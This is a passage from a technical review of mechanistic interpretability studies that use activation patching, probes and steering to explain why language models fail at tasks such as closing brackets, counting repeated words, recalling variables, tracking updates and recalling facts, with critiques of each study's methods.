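Patching can identify different components depending on whether activations are copied from the successful run into the failed one or the other way around. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Suppose the failed prompt has two random words instead. Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize",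 so the neuron alone is sufficient. Restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. In the opposite direction, overwriting either one with its activation from the failed run breaks the successful run, so both are necessary.

Busigin and Pinter used both directions. In pairs with the same first piece, putting the failed run's attention output into the successful run reduced similarity to the successful word only from 0.94 to 0.92, so the success did not depend on which of the two outputs the model received. Removing the feedforward layer's output lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, so the model needs that layer for full success but achieves much of that success without it.

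Researchers who have no natural failure to study can make one by corrupting a prompt that works. They either replace key words with similar ones or add random noise to the vectors that represent those words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model names who receives an object. After a name replacement, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). After noise, restoring the same heads recovered only 0.49.

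The noise seems to put the model into a state that ordinary text does not produce. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Noise can also exaggerate an effect. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, it produced a peak in the feedforward layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible.

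The results also depend on which word the researcher replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject, they found at most one of the three main name mover heads. They found all three with nearly every variant of the method when they changed the names in the first clause instead.

The choice of metric can hide harmful components. In GPT-2, head 10 of layer 11 pushes the model away from the right name. That name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the failed runs, which left little room for it to fall. Restoring the head lowered the probability by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads, but the effect was clear in the logit difference. Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

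Patching several layers at once has a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer alone. On factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the single-layer sum for windows of three, five and ten layers. The layers in a window may work together, or patching them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result does not show which layer in the window matters. The three heads in the word study also had a larger effect together, closing 39% of the gap, while one closed 17% alone and the other two closed 7% as a pair.

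Compensation makes single patches look even weaker. In words split into five pieces, the middle positions pass information from the first piece to the last. Busigin and Pinter damaged these positions separately and then together. Damaging all of them together reduced canonicity by up to 21%, 1.6 times the sum of the separate losses. When they damaged only one, the others made up for part of the loss, much as backup heads do.

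Testing every component separately is slow, because each patch needs its own run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects from the gradient. For an activation $a$ and a metric $m$, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of a patch is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{successful}} - a_{\text{failed}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{failed}}$$

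The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with the activation, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant up to the new value. The researcher needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation is decent for small changes, such as one head's output, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using it to choose which activations to check with real patches.

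### A repaired step or a copied answer

A late patch can succeed by bringing a finished answer into the failed run from the donor, the run that supplies the activation. This possibility affects *Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of audio language models, which take sound as well as text. The researchers placed a background sound, such as rain, behind the first spoken turn of a conversation. After up to 16 turns, they asked the model to choose the sound from four options. Accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, was 0.70 when the question came immediately and 0.56 in the longest conversations.

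The model had not simply lost the sound. In failed runs with 16 turns, a linear probe at layer 25 of 28 still identified it 48% of the time, where guessing among ten sounds would give 10%. Xiao and colleagues then overwrote the activation at the last token of layer 25 with one from another run, using three sorts of donor:

| Donor for the failed runs (16 turns) | Accuracy after the patch |
|---|---|
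| None | 0.13 |
| Different sound | 0.17 |
| Same sound, failed run | 0.22 |
| Same sound, successful run | 0.75 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the failed runs still contain the sound, but in a form that the last layers cannot use. The donor controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would help. But copying the donor's answer would produce the same pattern, because the successful donor has the right answer, the donor with a different sound has an answer that is wrong here, and the failed donor has already gone wrong. Counting how often the donor with a different sound made the model choose the donor's sound would help distinguish the two explanations.

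Their layer control is also inconclusive. Inserting the donor activation eight layers earlier raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, which Xiao and colleagues take as evidence that the useful information is concentrated in later layers. But the inserted vector still came from layer 25, and the earlier layer normally holds a different kind of vector, so the patch could fail for that reason alone. A fair test would copy each layer's activation into the same layer.

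They also tried to repair the failures by increasing attention to the first turn or suppressing attention to the others. The largest gain was 3.7 points, compared with 1.3 for a randomly chosen turn. This is evidence that the failures aren't simply caused by the last token attending too little to the first turn, but each edit covered only one layer.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a smaller study, has the same ambiguity. It compared true and false answers that a model gave to the same prompt. Copying an early activation from a correct run fixed 8 of 24 false answers. Copying from correct runs on other, randomly chosen prompts fixed 6 of 48, and the difference just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). Even a clear difference wouldn't rule out that the patch only copies an answer, because runs on other prompts don't contain the right answer to copy.

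Random donors and random components are still worth including because they rule out cruder explanations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two such controls on prompts that teach a model a rule through examples. In one, the donor follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so any repair must come from something more general than the tokens. The other patches an equal number of heads chosen at random from outside the proposed circuit.

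Patching early layers provides another check, since a position cannot supply an answer before any relevant information has reached it. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching the model StableLM-2 appeared to restore the right answer completely at every layer, including the earliest. This happened because the code numbered the layers inconsistently, so the saved activations contained nearly finished results whichever layer it was supposed to be patching. The results might have looked convincing if only late layers had been patched.

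The most direct test uses a donor prompt with a different correct answer. Suppose the receiving prompt is "What is the capital of Japan?" and the donor is "What is the currency of France?" If the patch carries the finished answer, the model should output "euro". If it carries only the task of naming a currency, the model should apply it to Japan and output "yen". Using "What is the currency of Japan?" as the donor would not distinguish the two explanations, because the expected output is "yen" under both.

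*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports 1,994 cases where the two explanations predicted different outputs. The patched model gave the donor's answer in 12 of them and the recombined answer in 1,969. With ordinary donors, the donor's own answer was also the recombined one, and the same patch made the model appear to follow the donor in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run. A researcher using only ordinary donors could easily have concluded that the model was copying the donor's answer.

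The word study has this limitation, since "po" combined with the receiver's "or" gives the donor's own word, "poor". A donor such as "po|et" would distinguish the two explanations, because copying predicts "poet" in the patched run and recombination predicts "poor". Busigin and Pinter's other results favour recombination, because attention's output in layer 1 is almost the same for words with the same first piece. Yang and colleagues largely avoid the problem by averaging over many countries' capitals, so the result does not single out Tokyo.

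Researchers can also vary one input at a time. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests a route that should carry $D$, one of three variables in a calculation. When the donor differed only in $D$, patching the route gave exactly the donor's answer in 81%, 79% and 43% of cases in three separately trained models. When the donor differed only in one of the other two variables, its answer did not transfer. A route that carried finished answers would have transferred them in both situations.

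The right explanation for a patch's effect can depend on the patch's depth. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), each prompt had its own random table mapping languages to symbols. The predicted output was the symbol for the donor's language in the receiver's table, a symbol that appeared nowhere in the donor's prompt. Patches at layers 36 to 42 gave interpretable evidence of this recombination. Deeper patches replaced the late computation entirely, and the model produced the donor's own symbol.

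## Wrong outputs when the right answer is present inside

When a patch turns a wrong answer into a right one, the failed run may have lacked the right answer, or it may have contained it but produced another. A model that lacks the information needs better training or a better prompt. If the model has the right answer but outputs a wrong one, a small internal change may be enough. Four studies argue that the right answer was present in failed runs, in tasks as simple as closing brackets, counting words, recalling a variable and keeping track of an update.

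### Brackets that do not balance

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models unfinished lines of Python such as "print(str(str(454". The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to three models with about 7 billion. Every model has a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so the right continuation here is the token ")))". There are four sub-tasks, one for each token, and each has 350 prompts for finding components and 150 for testing. Within a sub-task, the prompts differ only in the three-digit number.

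Every model scored at least 99% with one or two brackets. Accuracy with three or four varied widely:

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues scored attention heads and feedforward neurons one at a time, by applying the logit lens to each one's output at the last token, $h_c$, to get the logits $\ell_c = h_c^\top W_U$. They used two algorithms:

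1. **Accuracy.** A component is correct on a prompt if it gives the right bracket token $t$ at least as high a logit as the other three bracket tokens.
2. **Promotion.** A component promotes a token if $\ell_c[t] \geq 0.5 \max(\ell_c)$, that is, if the token gets at least half of the component's highest logit. Recall is the share of prompts needing a token on which the component promotes it. Precision is the share of prompts on which it promotes the token that really need it.

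In CodeLlama-7b, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, head 0 of layer 30 (L30H0) was correct on almost 100% of prompts in all four sub-tasks, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison slightly favours the head, because it had to pick the right token from only four, while the model had to pick it from its entire vocabulary. Still, the head clearly responds to the number of open brackets. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

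Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, only L30H0 reached 70% accuracy on all four sub-tasks. No head reached it on exactly three, six reached it on two, and 27 on just one. Those 27 are weak evidence of any ability to match brackets, because the right token never changes within a sub-task. A head that favoured "))))" on every prompt would score 100% on the four-bracket sub-task. More than a dozen heads in GPT-2 XL reached 70% on that sub-task, although the model itself got every prompt in it wrong.

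Most components also had low precision. For example, one CodeLlama neuron has ")" near the bottom of its token ranking and both ")))" and "))))" near the top. When the prompt needs one bracket, the neuron's activation is negative on average, which raises ")". Its activation is positive on average when the prompt needs four, but it can't raise "))))" without also raising ")))".

### How unreliable components outweigh reliable ones

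Because components add their outputs together, the model's preference for the right token $t$ over a wrong one $t'$ is roughly the sum of their separate preferences:

$$\text{logit}(t) - \text{logit}(t') \approx \sum_c \big(\ell_c[t] - \ell_c[t']\big)$$

Suppose one reliable head adds 2 in favour of the correct ")))" and ten unreliable components each add 0.3 in favour of "))". The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model writes one bracket too few. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.6 raises its contribution to 3.2 and the total to +0.2, so the model gets the answer right without any component having learned anything new.

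Rai and colleagues' steering method, RASTEER, ranks components by the number of sub-tasks they handle, then by F1, a combined score of precision and recall. It multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three-bracket and four-bracket sub-tasks. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Rai and colleagues could not explain this exception, since GPT-2 Medium has heads of similar quality and the method worked on that model.

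The jump from 0% to 100% is limited evidence, because 150 prompts that differ only in a number behave almost like one prompt. It is more convincing that strengthening the same heads left accuracy on one and two brackets near perfect. A general push towards longer tokens would have ruined those sub-tasks, so the strengthened heads must carry information about how many brackets are open.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about which heads the model needs. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads, one chosen by RASTEER and the other by activation patching, brought accuracy to about 100%. In the smaller GPT-2 models, strengthening heads chosen by patching did not help. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening the ten best RASTEER heads gave about 100% accuracy, but adding five heads that act at earlier token positions lowered it to 4%. A head can be necessary for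 a task and still lower accuracy when strengthened. RASTEER also does not change the unreliable components, so weakening them would test more directly whether they cause the errors.

To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues strengthened 20 heads and ran HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama solved one fewer problem (from 30.5% to 29.9%), Pythia one more (from 10.4% to 11.0%) and Llama 2 nine more (from 11.6% to 17.1%).

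Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction. GPT-2 XL may never compute the right answers to those problems, in which case there would be nothing to strengthen. A poor choice of heads could also explain the result.

Components also compete when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Some heads copy the false statement from the prompt, and others favour the fact. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9b. In Llama 3.1 8B, the competition started later and was strongest in the final layers. Researchers disagree about whether the heads that favour the fact suppress only statements that contradict what the model has learned, or suppress copying in general. If they suppress copying in general, strengthening them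 would also suppress a true statement in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) contrasts these hypotheses and cites an experiment on Pythia-1.4B in which strengthening such heads never brought factual answers above 20%.

### Ten apples counted as eight

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two larger Qwen models answered 10.

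Venkatesh argues that the failing models have the right count and that one feedforward block near the end overwrites it. The claim that they have the right count rests on a linear probe that predicts the count from the last token's activation. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe explained more than 99% of the variance at every layer after the embedding. But Venkatesh fitted and tested it on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples, and every extra apple made the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected only prompt length would do just as well. Lists with the same number of words but different numbers of apples would show whether the probe detects count or length. The probe's results also don't distinguish models that count correctly from those that fail, since it explained 86% and 84% of the variance at the final layers of the models that count correctly, compared with 93% in the failing Llama-3.2-3B.

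To locate the error, Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each attention and feedforward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, the feedforward block in layer 14 (L14) changed the top-ranked number from 12 to 8. This block therefore writes the wrong answer, but 12 was not the right count either. The lens gave 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15. The evidence is better in Llama-3.2-3B, where the feedforward block in layer 26 (L26) changed 10 to 14 on the ten-apple prompt. But the lens also gave 10 for lists of 11 and 12 apples.

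The ablations differ in the same way. Venkatesh replaced L14's output with zeros in the smaller model, and L26's output with its average on lists of different words in the larger one:

| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | Llama-3.2-1B, L14 set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, L26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
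| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Removing L14 never produced the right count, and it made the one correct answer wrong. Averaging L26 brought the answers close to the true count for lists of up to 12 apples. The average comes from a list of ten different words, for which the model answers 11, so it may explain part of the shift to 11, but it can't explain the answers of 8, 9 and 13. The L26 result therefore supports the claim that a late block suppresses a roughly correct count, while the L14 result shows only that L14 influences some answers.

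Changing the prompt's format provides successes to compare with the failure. Llama-3.2-3B counts correctly if commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the apples. L26 raises the logit of 14 relative to 10 by 1.75 with spaces, but lowers it by between 2.1 and 4.1 with the other separators. The model also answers correctly when the instruction begins with "how many", even though L26 still favours 14 by 1.06. L26 alone therefore does not determine whether the model fails.

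All of this mechanistic analysis uses one prompt per condition. Venkatesh ran each condition with ten random seeds, but the model always picked its most probable token, so the ten runs were identical and provide no more evidence than one.

### A variable the model fails to recall

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used many more prompts. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds 256 filler tokens, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds another 256 filler tokens and asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word twelve times. In some errors the model wrote something outside a list of about 50 candidate words, and in others it chose the wrong candidate. For the wrong-candidate errors, Karim and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could identify the right word from the final-layer activation.

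For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right on 73.9% of these errors in the best of four conditions, compared with a chance rate of 2% for 50 candidates. Its accuracy was 39.0% with 512 filler tokens, and 35.4% and 12.4% in the two conditions of a harder task that reassigns the same key several times. Halfway through the model, at layer 18, accuracy was only 8.3% even in the best condition.

Chance is also an easy baseline to beat here, because the prompt assigns only two of the 50 words. A decoder that identified both words but could not distinguish which belonged to KEY1 would be right half the time. Of the 73.9% and 39.0% results, only the first is above 50%. The template for the harder task assigns three values, so the equivalent baseline is 33%.

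Selecting only the errors makes the problem worse. If the prompt contains "apple" and "banana" and the model wrongly answers "banana", the right answer must be "apple". A decoder could find it by choosing the word the model did not prefer, even with no information about which key holds which word.

Karim and colleagues also estimated how much information about the right value $V$ reaches the model's choice $Y$. With $M$ candidates, an error rate $\varepsilon$ and the entropy $h(\varepsilon)$ of a yes-or-no event with that probability, Fano's inequality gives

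$$I(V;Y) \geq \log M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log(M-1)$$

The model chose the right candidate 25.5% of the time, so its choice carries at least 0.45 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Putting the probe's accuracy on the model's errors into the same formula gives 2.32 nats. Karim and colleagues call this second figure a proxy, because looking only at errors can change the distribution of right answers. The model's figure is also a minimum, so the difference of 1.87 nats does not measure how much information the model left unused.

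Karim and colleagues paired the probe with two interventions. In one, they repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, which raised accuracy with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. This is a practical remedy, but it would work equally well if the model had lost the value completely, because it puts the answer back into the prompt close to the question.

The other is activation patching, which is more informative. The successful and failed prompts had the same keys and values in the same positions and differed only in the filler. Copying late attention outputs from the successful run into the failed one restored up to 18% of the logit gap in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2b-it. Both runs have the same right answer, so the patch may simply carry that answer over. In Gemma, ablating one head increased the right word's margin over its competitor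 by 0.51, and ablating another reduced it by 0.32. These results support the idea that late attention heads compete.

The results do not support the further claim that late feedforward layers corrupt the answer. Copying the last feedforward output from the successful run into the failed one changed the gap by −20% in Qwen and −19% in Gemma. If that layer had caused the error, this should have helped.

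### Decodable, but perhaps not used

A probe learns its own way of reading an activation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information it finds may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a vision transformer trained to count shapes in images. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a separate summary token that produces the answer. In the final layers, a probe on a single patch containing a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying one shape's activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2.

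This model counted every image correctly. Unused decodable information is therefore normal, and finding it in a failed run does not explain the failure.

Even if a probe decodes the right answer on every error, this does not show that information is lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation contain $Z$ exactly. The model gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of $Z - 2$, so it always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. A probe on the activation is right on every one of these errors. But the logits also preserve $Z$, since the logit for answer 1 is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1. The fault is a constant bias against answer 1. The example also shows the effect of selecting only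 errors, because a rule that always guesses 1 would be right on all of them.

One proposed test compares two decoders on the same errors, one trained on the final activation and one on the logits. If the activation contains something the logits lack, its decoder should do better. A trial used Pythia-1.4B with prompts that assign six values. On 193 errors of the fully trained model, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, with no detectable difference in their log loss, a measure that also takes confidence into account. With only 20 training examples per class, the trial could have missed a real advantage for the activation decoder. In another test, six models tracked a variable through Python programs. A probe often found the right value when the model did not, but it never beat the model's own logits.

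In such cases, the right answer reaches the output layer but ranks below a wrong one. This fits the bracket study better than the idea that the answer is cut off from the output. It may also apply to the 73.9% result, because the model's unembedding matrix is applied to a normalized version of the same final-layer vector that the probe uses.

### Old values that win over updates

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the best-controlled evidence of the four studies. In its conversations, a user changes a preference, such as their learning style from "visual" to "reading", and later asks for the current one. Of 1,200 answers, Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 and an old value of the right preference in 589.

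In simpler lists of assignments, the model was almost perfect when no line reassigned the variable, even at equal length, so prompt length doesn't explain these errors. When lines did reassign it, the model gave an old value of the same variable in 331 of its 333 errors.

On old-value errors, a probe of the final layer gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it between 3.2% and 6.4%. The probe also beats a stricter baseline, which guesses among the values that the conversation mentions for the preference. There are always at least two such values, so this baseline can't exceed 50%. After adjusting for prompt length, the probability that the probe gave the current value was about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the value is slightly less clear in the failed runs.

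Guo and colleagues note that the probe's learned readout differs from the model's own. In one of several interventions, they steered the final-layer activation towards the current value and away from the competing one, and compared this with steering along a random direction of equal length. The targeted steering reduced repeats of the original kind of error by 39.5 percentage points more than the random steering in Qwen, and by 69.5 points more in Llama. The effect therefore depends on the direction, but the intervention supplied the right answer just before the output, so it could work even if the model had lost that answer.

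Early in the training of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering towards the known right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering in a random direction repaired 12. Yet at the same stage, in a separate test, a probe did only slightly better than guessing. It found the right answer on 74 of 321 errors (23%, against 17% for guessing among the six values in the prompt), so steering may repair errors even when the right answer isn't already present inside the model.

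Patching keys is a better test. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and the match determines how much attention that position gets. Replacing a key changes where the head attends without inserting an answer. Guo and colleagues paired 120 failed prompts with successful ones in which the earlier assignments belonged to other variables, and measured how much of the gap between the current and the old value each replacement restored:

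| Replaced in Qwen's failed run | Gap restored |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |

Late residual-stream activations may contain the finished answer. The old keys do not contain it, and replacing them closed half the gap. The current value was therefore available to the model, but competition from the old values kept the model from outputting it.

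Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Removing the heads that favour old values corrected 38.4% of the errors not used to choose those heads, compared with an average of 8.7% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The best random sets corrected nearly 30%, so the advantage is real but smaller than the averages suggest.

The failure in Pythia also develops as the conversation continues. Repairing the key of the update corrected 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first. The probe's probability for the current value also fell from 0.81 to 0.35, compared with at most about 0.22 with shuffled labels. In this model, the information about the current value weakens, and competing information outweighs what remains.

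The attention explanation is less certain for Llama than for Qwen. Of Qwen's attention to old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in successes. In Llama the difference was 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Guo and colleagues still corrected errors in both models by redirecting attention. Adding a bias to the attention scores of the current value's tokens and subtracting it from those of the old values corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B without spoiling any correct answers, and a simpler version corrected 208 of 487 in Qwen2.5-7B. Across the five models with a bias adjusted to each prompt, the gains were larger than those from random heads or random positions. Attention can therefore control Llama's answer, even though a shift in attention may not have caused its failures.

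This method needs a separate program to identify the current value. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding that value to the prompt as a reminder raised accuracy from 41.7% to 65.4%, and redirecting attention raised it to 88.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reminder worked better, reaching 88.0% compared with 68.9% for redirecting attention.

Larger models also make mistakes with updates. After logs of 2,048 operations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named a slot's current content in 9 of 40 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18. Both were right in all 40 when the prompt gave the final state directly. Guo and colleagues could not inspect these models' internals. Following the logs takes many dependent steps, so the models may never have computed the right state.

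### Repairing errors without supplying the answer

*Legible Failures* (2026) tests a repair that does not depend on knowing the right answer to each prompt. On prompts with six assigned values, a probe reads the activation $h$ and picks a value $\hat c$. If the model's own answer $e$ is different, the method changes the activation to

$$h' = h + 0.5\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e\|}$$

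where $\mu_{\hat c}$ and $\mu_e$ are the average activations for the two values in training examples. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The target comes entirely from the failed run itself, so a successful repair shows that the run contained enough information to correct the answer, though only with the help of a trained probe.

Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models, with an interval from 6.6 to 28.0. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared this repair with steering towards other targets on 271 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. Steering towards the probe's choice fixed 174 errors, steering towards the known right answer fixed 241, and steering in a random direction fixed 21. The repair can also spoil a right answer when the probe is wrong. The eight models kept between 64% and 97% of their correct answers.

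## False facts and where recall breaks down

In the previous section's tasks, the prompt contained everything the model needed. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to find the answer in its weights. Early layers add facts about the subject, Beats Music, to the activation at the subject's last token. Later layers use the relation, "is owned by", to pick out one of those facts and carry it to the end of the prompt. The model can therefore give a false answer, or hallucinate, because the early layers never added the right fact or because the later layers picked another one.

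### How a model recalls a fact

The first stage came to light through causal tracing, the form of activation patching from which much of the later work descends. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapting a statistical method called causal mediation analysis. They compared clean, corrupted and patched runs of GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle", and corrupted each prompt by adding noise to the subject's vectors. For the right answer $o$ and a restored activation $h$, they defined a total effect and an indirect effect:

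$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect is the part that restoring one activation recovers. Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates the feedforward peak, so its exact size is doubtful.

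Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the later stages of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over a window of layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject in somewhat later layers lowered it by up to 60%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

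By then the subject's activation contains far more than the answer. The logit lens decodes the activation for "Iron Man" into tokens including "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 decoded tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment and traced it mainly to the early feedforward layers. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the requested attribute. Geva and colleagues saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

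Both studies explain correct recall. Meng and colleagues caused failures by adding noise, and Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so neither study shows which stage fails when a model gets a fact wrong without interference.

### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed comparison of correct and hallucinated recall, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They gave three models about 80,000 fill-in prompts such as "The capital city of France is", each with a single right answer. They looked only at capitalized next tokens, which avoids counting "the" as a false fact.

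To sort the errors, they applied the logit lens to each feedforward output at the subject's last token and noted the best rank the right answer reached in any layer. If the answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction failure. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment failure.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
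|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The right token reached the top 1% for the great majority of correct answers, so the rule is sensible, but it is also lenient. If the layers were independent, a random token would reach the top 1% in at least one of Llama-2's 32 layers more than a quarter of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but some errors probably still count as extraction failures by chance. The rule can also miss real extraction failures, because the lens is least reliable in early layers, as Yu and colleagues note.

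They then used patching to check whether the two kinds of error involve different parts of the model. The usual procedure needs a successful run, and here the model had failed on the prompt. So they added noise to the subject's vectors and kept only noise samples that moved the model towards the right answer $o$ and away from its false answer $o'$. Their measure of hallucination is the log ratio of the two probabilities:

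$$y = \log \frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

Call this $y$ in the original failed run, $y'$ in the noisy run, and $y''$ when the noisy run receives one activation $z$ from the failed run. The indirect effect of $z$ is the amount of hallucination that it brings back:

$$\text{IE}(z) = y'' - y'$$

If $y$ is 2, $y'$ is −1 and $y''$ is 0.5, restoring the activation closes half of the gap between $y'$ and $y$. The average indirect effect is the mean of $y'' - y'$ over prompts and noise samples. The paper prints the formula as $y'' - y$, which compares the patched run with the wrong baseline. For a given prompt and noise sample, this error shifts every component's effect by the same amount, so it does not change which layers rank highest.

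The largest patching effects came from lower feedforward layers at the subject in enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers at the last position in extraction failures. This fits the proposed stages well, and the rule for sorting failures did not use the patching results.

The successful run is the weak point, because random noise cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Noise can suppress the false answer until the right one is no longer much less probable, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe for failed runs in general. The printed cutoff for accepting a noise sample, $y' < 1$, even allows runs in which the false answer is still more than twice as probable as the right one. The patching therefore shows which components produce the false answer, but not that restoring them would produce a true one.

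Yu and colleagues also looked for differences outside the layers they had patched. In extraction failures, the subject's input vector was more strongly associated with the false answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17). In enrichment failures, both associations were weak (0.81 and 0.47). Noise failed to shift the model towards the right answer 86% of the time in enrichment failures and 45% of the time in extraction failures. They also report that the model is less certain in enrichment failures, but their averages show lower entropy, and so more certainty, in enrichment failures (4.54) than in extraction failures (4.76).

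Their repair fine-tunes the model on questions it got wrong. It adds to ordinary training on the right answers by strengthening the right answer in the decoded feedforward outputs and weakening the false one in the decoded attention outputs. On paraphrases of the training questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama-2 reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its previously correct answers, compared with 82.3%. Across three models and two benchmarks, the gain on paraphrases ranged from 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points.

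This useful improvement suggests that these components are good places to train. But the training supplies the right answers, so the model could do better by learning new facts there even if nothing in those layers was broken.

### Features for known and unknown names

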